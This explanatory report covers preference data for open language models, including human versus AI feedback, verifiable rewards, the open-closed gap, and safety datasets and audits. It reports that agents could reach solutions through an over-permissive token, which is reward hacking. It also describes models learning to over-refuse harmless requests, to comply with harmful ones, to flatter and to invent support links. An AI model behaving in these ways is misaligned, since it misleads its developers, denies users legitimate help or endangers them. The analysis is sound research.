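Avoiding closed models completely is harder. Geng and colleagues used none for their preference pairs, but the Tülu model they trained had already been trained on some of GPT-4o's answers during instruction tuning. Half of Olmo 3's pairs came entirely from Alibaba's Qwen models. If the American accusations against Alibaba are correct, a project that trains on Qwen's answers may be learning indirectly from closed American models, and it has no way to check.

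## Does the lack of human preference data make open models worse?

Better preference data makes a better chat model. There is much weaker evidence that the preferences have to come from people, and almost none that a shortage of human comparisons is the main reason open models trail closed ones. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models on one broad index. But developers of open and closed models also differ in computing power, base models and other training data, so the gap doesn't measure how much human comparisons matter.

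### Three claims and how to test them

The complaint that open models suffer from a lack of human data combines three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Better preference data improves a model | Train the same model several times with the same method, changing only the preference data |
| Human judgments improve it more than AI feedback does | Have people and a language model judge the same pairs of answers, then train the same model on each set of labels |
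| Open models trail closed ones because they lack human comparisons | Retrain a closed model without its human comparisons, or give similar ones to an open model, and see how far the gap changes |

Researchers have compared preference datasets many times. Direct comparisons of human and AI labels are rarer, and the prompts or answers usually differ as well as the labels. Only a developer with a large private collection of human preference data could retrain a closed model without that data, and none seems to have published such an experiment.

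### How much the choice of data matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of public preference datasets. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, on each of 14 datasets. They then tested each model on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

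The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out safety.

| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Nectar | Language model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
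| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Website users | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Site visitors | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Site visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

UltraFeedback raised the average by 4.2 points, while the 2024 Arena votes lowered it by 5.3. Most of the improvement was in truthfulness and instruction following. Factual knowledge changed by at most a point, whichever dataset the researchers used. This is to be expected, since a comparison can teach a model which kind of answer people like but contains few new facts.

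Larger datasets were not reliably better. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs. Both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the researchers think these scores matter more than having strong models write the answers. Using UltraFeedback's single overall score for each answer, instead of the average of the separate scores, lowered the result from 61.0 to 60.3.

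The researchers then changed other parts of the training, one at a time:

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add DPO on UltraFeedback | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Use PPO instead of DPO | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Use a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Add maths and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points. It helped most with coding and made truthfulness worse. The larger reward model mainly improved the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on five more datasets raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained with it got slightly worse. The choice of preference data therefore mattered more than the algorithm or the reward model, at least among the options tested.

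Preference training with PPO and a large reward model also improved a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 61.3 to 65.8. Later datasets have brought further gains. Tülu 3's preference mixture beat UltraFeedback, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons improved a Llama model that Meta had already tuned.

### Human labels or AI labels?

The best AI-labelled set in Ivison and colleagues' comparison beat the best human-labelled one by 2.9 points. That result was useful for choosing a dataset in 2024, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than people, because UltraFeedback also has newer and more varied answers than HH-RLHF, and a language model scored some of the instruction-following tests.

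Arena's low averages are also a misleading measure of how well people can teach a model to be helpful, because they come from the safety tests. Without those tests, the 2023 votes were the best human data in the table. Their instruction-following score was close to the 51.1 from UltraFeedback's overall scores, even though Arena had about a third as many pairs.

Two of the datasets came from the same project, AlpacaFarm, one labelled by humans and the other by GPT-4. The model averaged 56.8 before training on either set, 56.2 after training on the human labels, and 56.9 after training on GPT-4's. Neither set helped much, and the comparison is uneven because GPT-4 labelled twice as many pairs. In a later Skywork experiment, however, careful human filtering improved the reward model much more than filtering by language models alone.

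None of these tests included a large private preference dataset. Llama 2 allows a rough comparison, because Meta released both the base model and a chat model trained on preference data Meta had collected. Ivison and colleagues tested Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model alongside their best Tülu model, which had the same base but was trained on preferences labeled by GPT-4.

| Category | Meta's Llama 2 Chat | Best Tülu 2 model |
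|---|---:|---:|
| Factual knowledge | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 24.7 | 53.9 |
| Coding | 36.9 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 88.0 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 51.2 | 55.8 |

Meta's model was far ahead on truthfulness and far behind on reasoning. Most of the reasoning gap can't be due to preference data, since Tülu scored 47.8 before it was trained on any. The truthfulness gap might be, but Meta's instruction tuning was different too. The results do show that an open model could compete with Meta's, even though Meta had more than a million private human comparisons.

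### Matching the reward model to the language model

Public preference data may suit a particular model badly because other models wrote the answers being compared. *RewardBench 2* has some of the clearest evidence on this. Its PPO experiments began with an instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO had raised the same model's average to 60.3.

Reward models that matched the Tülu model reached about the same level as DPO, almost regardless of their benchmark scores, which ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The high-scoring reward models that barely improved the language model had started from Llama Instruct, which is in the same Llama 3.1 family as Tülu's base model but received its later training from Meta instead of Ai2. Results also dropped when a reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO.

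The same benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models pick the best of several answers. The researchers had a Tülu model write 16 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

The difference probably arises because picking an answer doesn't change the model that wrote it. The reward model only has to rank 16 ordinary answers, whereas PPO changes the model, which leaves room for reward hacking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on an earlier benchmark even went with worse results after RLHF.

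The successful reward models were trained on Tülu 3's preference mixture, and only a small share of those pairs included an answer from the Tülu model itself. The project had to train its own reward model, but it didn't need new comparisons for every round. PPO also provides some of the benefit of on-policy data without new labels, because the reward model scores the current model's answers.

Reusing comparisons doesn't always work, though. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that Hugging Face had tried to train one model on comparisons collected for another, and failed. Those comparisons came from a small contract, but Meta's reward model for social chat characters also became outdated quickly.

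### Automatic checks in maths and code

Verifiable rewards don't become outdated as human comparisons do, because a program can score whatever the current model writes. If a maths problem has a known answer, or code has tests, nobody needs to judge which of two attempts is better.

Many developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$. The method then calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

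$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$, so training makes the correct answers more probable. GRPO doesn't need PPO's value function, because it uses the group's mean reward as the expected score.

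If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems of the right difficulty. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes removing reasoning problems that the starting model solved at least seven times out of eight. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai looked for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Z.ai's model could then learn from its own attempts, although closed models had helped to choose the problems.

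A checker usually tests only the result, so a model can earn the reward in ways nobody intended. The K2-Horizon team gave its training environments a GitHub access token to avoid download limits. The token accidentally also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the agents could find the solutions.

### Where someone still has to judge

Programs can check some features of writing. K2-Horizon's training includes rules about features such as length, punctuation and required keywords, and the model earns partial credit for meeting some of them. But following the rules doesn't make the writing good. Someone asking whether to leave a job needs an answer that fits their circumstances, and two sensible advisers might disagree about what to recommend.

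A translation may keep a sentence's meaning but sound stiff or rude to a native speaker. A language model can judge this only if it knows the language well, and public human comparisons are scarce outside English.

The usual substitute for human preference data is a rubric and an AI judge. Each of K2-Horizon's multi-turn conversations has several criteria, and a language model judges each criterion separately. This works best when people can describe a good answer in advance. It is harder to write criteria for charm, or for when a joke would be welcome.

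Human judgment also goes into the rewards themselves. When K2-Horizon's training includes a question with a known answer, a correct reply earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.25. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of $p$, so the model does better to answer whenever

$$p > 0.25.$$

That is reasonable for a pub quiz, but a pharmacist would probably want a much higher threshold. Although this part of the training uses no comparisons, somebody still had to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

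### What developers disclose about human preferences

Technical reports on leading open-weight models describe much less human preference data than *Llama 2* did in 2023. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest change: DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model trained on many human labels, even for tasks whose results are hard to check.

DeepSeek instead prepared training tasks with rubrics and had the model itself judge the answers. Reinforcement learning improved the model's judging and its answering together. The company says this gave better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". "Minimal" could mean hundreds of labels or tens of thousands, and DeepSeek doesn't report an experiment to support the claim.

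Z.ai kept more of the older approach. For general tasks such as writing, role-play and translation, it trained GLM-5 using fixed rules, trained reward models and language models acting as judges. Z.ai found that the trained reward models scored more consistently than the judges but were easier to exploit. Its description does not specify whether people or models supplied the judgments used to train the reward models.

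Z.ai also had human experts write answers for GLM-5 to learn from. It explains that models trained only on other models' text tend to become wordy and formulaic. The experts' answers are human data, but they are examples, like those used in the first stage of InstructGPT, rather than comparisons. Annotation vendors helped Z.ai create maths and science problems as well.

K2-Horizon's largest model learned through separate training runs for search, office work, tool use, reasoning and instruction following, with rewards from programs and AI judges. The team bought some research-style problems from vendors, so even a fully open project may rely on purchased expert work. The team also made preference pairs for two of the smaller models without needing anyone to choose between answers, using cases in which a model had got stuck repeating itself.

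NVIDIA seems to have found more use for preference training. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, recorded in June 2026, Timbers says a traditional RLHF stage brought "pretty massive gains" to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 at Ai2, thinks developers abandoned some preference methods based on changing fashions rather than on evidence from careful experiments.

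Lambert guesses in the same conversation that most leading developers still use some human preference data but rely much more on synthetic data. Outsiders can't easily check this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If a developer's report doesn't mention human comparisons, that is weak evidence that the developer used none.

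### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

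The result depends a little on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores sooner with models they hadn't released.

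Other measures mostly give a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months across a broad set of abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so public tests may understate the gap somewhat.

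Fully open models are further behind, but K2-Horizon has narrowed the gap. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters. Its developers compared it with four open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and it came first or second on most tests of coding and agent work. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, on one test of tool use. It was weaker on expert-level science.

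Those rivals weren't the newest. The K2-Horizon report appeared in November, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5.2 to June and its successor, GLM-5.3, to August. It is therefore fair to call the best fully open model competitive with open-weight models from earlier in 2026, but not to say that it has caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Other explanations for the gap

Changing the base model alone can raise scores as much as preference training does. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same instruction-tuning data. The average score was 56.8 for the Llama 2 model and 61.3 for the Llama 3 model, a 4.5-point difference that was slightly larger than their gain from DPO on UltraFeedback.

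DeepSeek's two V4 base models differ even more. Before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the larger one answered 55.2% of questions correctly on a test of simple facts, and the smaller one 30.1%. Preference training did little for factual knowledge in Ivison's experiments, so no set of comparisons is likely to close that gap.

Computing power varies widely too. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining DeepSeek's larger model took about 4.5 times as much computation as K2-Horizon's:

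$$\frac{49\text{ billion} \times 33\text{ trillion}}{23.6\text{ billion} \times 15.1\text{ trillion}} \approx 4.5.$$

Some developers learn more from closed models than others do. Some Chinese labs buy training environments from the same vendors as American labs. An organisation's size also matters. Lambert says Olmo 3's training was close to the limit of what Ai2 could coordinate, so the team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it. Larger companies can give each specialised skill to a separate group and combine the results.

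A lack of human data doesn't easily explain Ergo's position. Amazon can afford any annotation contract that Moonshot can, yet Ergo was about three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi, which is also open-weight. That difference was almost as large as Kimi's own gap to the frontier, so whatever put Moonshot ahead of Amazon could also account for much of Anthropic's lead over Moonshot.

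The lag is also weak evidence about the qualities for which human comparisons matter most. Benchmarks tend to use questions with answers that are easy to mark, and developers need people's preferences least for those tasks. An open model that caught up on such tests could still be worse at comforting someone or editing a speech, or it could be better, and the index wouldn't show either.

### The cases for human judgment and for AI feedback

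Those who think human judgment remains essential can point to companies' spending on it. Lambert estimated in 2024 that Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for Llama 3.1, even though good AI feedback already existed. DeepSeek and Z.ai have reduced the role of comparisons but still use some human annotation or writing. Z.ai's worry about formulaic prose is also plausible, because an AI judge with the same habits as the model may not detect them.

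Closed developers may gain more from user feedback than from paid comparisons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback. If this works well, an open project couldn't keep up just by buying a large preference dataset.

The argument for AI feedback rests on results from open projects. UltraFeedback beat every public dataset of human preferences in Ivison's tests. Tülu 3 matched Meta's versions of Llama 3.1 on average, and K2-Horizon competes with open-weight models from well-funded companies. An AI judge can also assess specialised work that an ordinary labeller wouldn't understand.

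For maths, code and most factual requests, this argument is the stronger one. Where automatic checks exist, they are more accurate than either kind of judge, and a good language model can handle many of the remaining cases. An open project with $500,000 would probably gain more from better problems, more computing power or a few expert-written rubrics than from another general set of comparisons.

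The answer is less clear for style, personal advice and poorly served languages, because programs and language models grade most of the tests. Skywork uses one affordable approach, in which people carefully check a small number of difficult cases and models label the rest. To find out whether this approach is enough, researchers would have to ask ordinary users, in their own languages, which version they preferred.

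## How do gaps in public data affect the safety of open models?

Public preference data gives open models few good examples of when to refuse. General collections often leave out harmful requests, and in the best-known safety collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the answer marked as better is often confused or harmful. Training on some widely used AI-labelled data even makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. Even so, open projects have matched Meta's models on automatic safety tests. Better data also can't protect a model from someone who downloads and retrains it.

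### What safety data has to teach

A model can make the mistake of helping with a harmful request, or of refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers call the second mistake over-refusal. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" will turn away someone who asks how to kill a frozen program on their computer.

Comparisons can teach a reward model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words, but only if the dataset includes both. Suppose every prompt in a dataset that contains "kill" is a violent request, and labellers always prefer the refusal. A reward model can fit these labels by learning to recognise violent requests, or by learning to reward a refusal whenever the word appears. The dataset needs comparisons in which the word is harmless and labellers prefer the helpful answer to rule out the second solution.

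A safety test has to measure both mistakes too, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. One simple measure of how well a model tells the two apart is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones has the same 30-point gap as a model that refuses 40% and 10%. The first model is more cautious, but it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

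Users also write in many languages and over many turns. A model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in Indonesian, or miss the harmful purpose of a conversation in which each message looks innocent on its own. Training data made up of single English questions is poorly suited to teaching a model to handle either case.

### What general preference data leaves out

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference contains very few comparisons that could show a model when to refuse, because Wang and colleagues used automatic and manual checks to remove prompts and answers that might be unsafe, including profanity, illegal or harmful content, stereotypes and personal information. This spared the annotators some unpleasant reading and probably made the data easier to publish. The dataset is one of the few public sources of comparisons in languages such as Korean and Vietnamese, but the filter covered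 all of it, so it doesn't help with safety in those languages either.

Other general datasets can make a model less safe. Judging by Ivison and colleagues' averages, their 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model had a safety score of about 92 before preference training. After DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, the score was about 67 with the 2023 votes and 58 with the 2024 votes. Visitors to a voting site have little reason to vote for a refusal, particularly if they came to see what the models would do.

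Some preference datasets don't cause this damage. The same model's safety score was about 92 after training on UltraFeedback and about 93 after training on HH-RLHF. But a developer can't assume that a dataset collected for helpfulness will have no effect on refusals.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

By 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited HH-RLHF and developers had used it to train over 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined what the dataset contains.

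For the "harmless" part of the dataset, Anthropic asked crowd workers to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. The workers then saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so the other became the preferred answer. Anthropic deliberately didn't define harm, hoping for more varied attempts. The requests ranged from questions about violent crimes to one about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, but the dataset doesn't record how serious each one was.

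The auditors read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 preferred answers, a tenth of the total.

| Category | What it includes | Share of preferred answers |
|---|---|---:|
| Acceptable | Refusing for safety reasons, or explaining why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Nonsense, repeating the question, failing to understand it or asking for more information | 44.5% |
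| Harmful | Doing what the harmful request asked, or expressing harmful views about a minority | 43.7% |

The harmful answers won only because the alternatives were worse, and the unhelpful ones won because a reply that misses the point of a dangerous request does little damage. Only one auditor read each conversation, so another auditor might have counted somewhat different shares, but even large errors would leave good refusals in the minority.

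A model can still learn from a comparison between two harmful answers, such as a mild insult preferred to a vicious one, much as models in the delta learning experiments learned from pairs of weak answers. But the comparison doesn't show that both answers are unacceptable. If a developer also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, as many do before DPO, the model will copy those answers' faults.

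### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose old models that had received no extensive safety training, so that any refusals the models learned would come from HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers for one pass through the data, then trained it with DPO for two more.

The researchers used three versions of the dataset: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which contains both harmless prompts that look dangerous and prompts that are unsafe. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published rates.

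| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts (%) | Refused safe prompts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | Full | 61.2 | 33.7 | 28 |
| | Without identity terms | 49.2 | 23.2 | 26 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| | Full | 44.2 | 16.0 | 28 |
| | Without identity terms | 39.3 | 17.2 | 22 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
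| | Full | 62.5 | 26.0 | 37 |
| | Without identity terms | 59.3 | 21.4 | 38 |

All three models clearly learned something about safety from the full dataset, since they refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones. But they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts.

Some of these refusals were apologies for not understanding the question, which the models had learned to make. They were included because the researchers counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. One would expect this from a model that had imitated the preferred answers, nearly half of which were unhelpful.

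The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. The researchers rewrote each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination with 50 identity terms, to make 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% with "older".

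A likely explanation is the distribution of these terms in HH-RLHF. "Young" and "old" appear more often in its helpful conversations, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmful requests. A model trained on this data can learn to treat the mention of certain groups as a warning sign, which would make it less helpful to someone asking an ordinary question about their own community.

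Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. But as the table shows, the models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and the gap between the two refusal rates hardly changed for GPT-2 and OPT and shrank for Pythia. The researchers intended this version only as an experiment. It would probably be better to add harmless questions about the same groups, with helpful answers marked as preferred.

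These rates don't describe current open models, which are much larger and usually learn to refuse during instruction tuning. Ivison and colleagues' result suggests that HH-RLHF does less damage to such a model. But a project that depends on public comparisons for its safety training would still train on the same unhelpful and harmful examples.

In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues also question a common explanation for over-refusal. Of 100 prominent papers they examined that cite Anthropic's work, half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or describe lost helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. Some conflict is unavoidable, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a poisoning would be harmful. But refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group protects nobody, and better data could reduce such refusals without making the model more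 dangerous.

### Later safety datasets

The *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, from Peking University, was an attempt to fix several of these problems (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It has 166,800 comparisons and 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, with each answer labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A team of 28 full-time workers labelled the data together with AI.

For many pairs, the labellers judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, so the dataset can show that one answer was both more helpful and more harmful than the other. Labellers also marked whether each answer was harmful in itself, which HH-RLHF does not record.

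To use these labels, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a second model that gives each answer a cost, $C(x,y)$. The cost model learns from the comparisons and also from the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\, C(x,y)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. If a harmful answer gets a cost of 2, the loss is only 0.13. If it gets a cost of −1, the loss is 1.31. This pushes every harmful answer above zero and every harmless one below it. When two harmful answers meet in a comparison, the milder one gets a lower cost, but both should still be positive. The language model then learns to earn a high helpfulness reward while keeping its cost within a limit.

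The researchers compared this approach with ordinary RLHF on a single overall judgment. The table shows how often each trained model beat its own earlier version.

| Starting model | Single judgment: helpfulness / harmlessness | Separate judgments: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

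Separate judgments gave better results on both qualities for all three models, which supports the auditors' view that part of the supposed trade-off comes from the data. However, the training method changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The Alpaca models were also easy to improve because they had only basic instruction tuning.

PKU-SafeRLHF still has gaps. It consists of single questions and answers, so it can't teach a model to recognise a harmful purpose that develops over a long conversation. Two language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, so those prompts may not resemble what real users ask. The main comparisons measure helpfulness and harmlessness but don't test over-refusal separately. The licence also forbids commercial use, so a company building a product on an open model can't simply add the data to its training.

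Two other public collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, fill different gaps. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each with a helpful answer, which directly addresses over-refusal. WildGuardMix labels prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, mainly for training filters. Neither consists of human comparisons, and language models wrote and labelled much of their content. Developers can still turn such data into preference pairs, and Wang and colleagues list WildGuard among the sources that newer reward-model datasets have combined.

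### How preference training weakened OLMo 2

A project can also damage its own safety training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, found this in two generations of Ai2's models. The earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), reports that OLMo 2 7B refused a certain type of harmful request after instruction tuning but often complied after DPO.

The researchers wanted to know which of the 378,000 preference pairs had caused the change. They began with 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and accepted afterwards. For each request, they recorded the network's average internal activity while it processed the refusal and while it processed the compliant answer, then subtracted the first from the second. The average of these differences is a direction, $v$, that represents the change from refusing to complying.

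Each preference pair gives a direction too. If $a(y)$ is the average activity for answer $y$, the pair's score is

$$\cos\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l),\; v\big).$$

A score near 1 means the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the way compliance differs from refusal. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the DPO training. It gave each new model 120 harmful requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected 100 answers to each request, and used GPT-5-mini to score the answers.

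| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other tests |
|---|---:|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No loss in maths, instruction following or over-refusal |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 78% | Small loss in maths |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% | No loss in maths |

This is strong evidence that the preference data caused much of the problem, because each new model started from the same checkpoint. Swapping labels also worked, which suggests that many were the wrong way round. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, while having a language model judge it cost $500. The cheaper method wasn't always better, since the language model's choices helped more when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

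Pairs at the other end of the ranking taught over-refusal. In one, a user asked for a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's television show, and the preferred answer declined, saying sarcasm was inappropriate. The same dataset was therefore training the model both to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

### The same problem in Dolci

In Goodfire's second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. They ran DPO on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained three on Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs and the largest, a version of Llama 3.1, on Tülu 3's preference data.

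Preference training improved the models' general abilities but weakened their protection against misuse, because they refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including XSTest prompts that only look harmful, which a developer might welcome. At least part of the change was therefore a greater willingness to answer anything.

The way Ai2 made the data suggests why this happened. The judge for Tülu 3 didn't score harmlessness, so an answer that carried out a harmful request could still score well for truthfulness and helpfulness, while a refusal was bound to look unhelpful. Part of Dolci used a similar judge. Dolci's delta pairs used no judge, so if the larger model complied and the smaller one refused, the pair rewarded compliance. Goodfire didn't test these explanations, but neither method does much to stop a careful refusal from being ranked below a harmful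 answer.

The new study also aimed to predict such effects before training. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts such as apologising or giving medical advice. They grouped preference pairs with similar content and measured whether a feature appeared more often in the preferred or the rejected answers. For a group of pairs $B$ and a set of related features, the result is

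$$\Delta = \text{average of } u \text{ inside } B \;-\; \text{average of } u \text{ outside } B,$$

where $u$ is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Suppose refusal features average −0.3 in a group of requests for illegal goods and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference is −0.35, which warns the developer that these pairs will teach the model to comply.

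The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how the features changed after DPO. They were less accurate (58%) for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt. The method also led to safety-relevant pairs in which a user presented a harmful request as fiction. The preferred answer accepted the fictional framing and helped, while the rejected one refused.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. Removing suspect pairs can stop a model from learning from them, but it can't teach the model to refuse more than the remaining data does. The most consistent method changed the reward and left the data alone:

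$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the data implies a reward of 2 for complying with a harmful request and 1 for refusing, and $s$ is 3 for complying and 0 for refusing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards become 0.5 and 1, so refusing now scores higher. Across the four models, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing over-refusal, and it kept much of the gain in general ability.

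*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's shorter account of the research, presents fixing the dataset more favorably than the paper does. It says training on the "debugged" data improves both safety and performance, but the paper's results depended much more on the choice of method. Goodfire sells a product based on this research, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the tests.

### Faults that were harder to remove

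Some of the unwanted behaviors learned from Dolci were narrow. After DPO, a model gave many more web links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. This could endanger someone who needs a support service quickly. The model had apparently learned from the preferred answers that helpful replies contain links, but not that the links have to work. Goodfire's methods reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

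Another group of pairs rewarded flattering responses to nonsensical ideas about physics, although scores on general tests of flattery changed little. Yet another group taught the model to write stories in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish. Hardly anyone would think to test for this, and the same search could find more serious behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

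Removing examples of objectionable fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop the model from becoming more likely to write it. The instruction-tuning data contained many more similar examples. Preference training can strengthen a behavior that a model learned earlier, even when the preference pairs no longer contain direct examples of it.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested filtering at that earlier stage, using 25,000 instruction-tuning examples and an OLMo model. The experiments removed the examples that seemed most responsible for various behaviours, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. One of the selection methods was based on Goodfire's, and the post's overall conclusion was that filtering works much worse than expected. Goodfire's success with one fault in OLMo 2 therefore doesn't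 guarantee that filtering will work in general.

### Why outsiders could find the cause

Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 had published the preference pairs, the training recipe and the models from before and after DPO. In a September article about the research, Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire saying the researchers "didn't have to guess" which part of the process was responsible.

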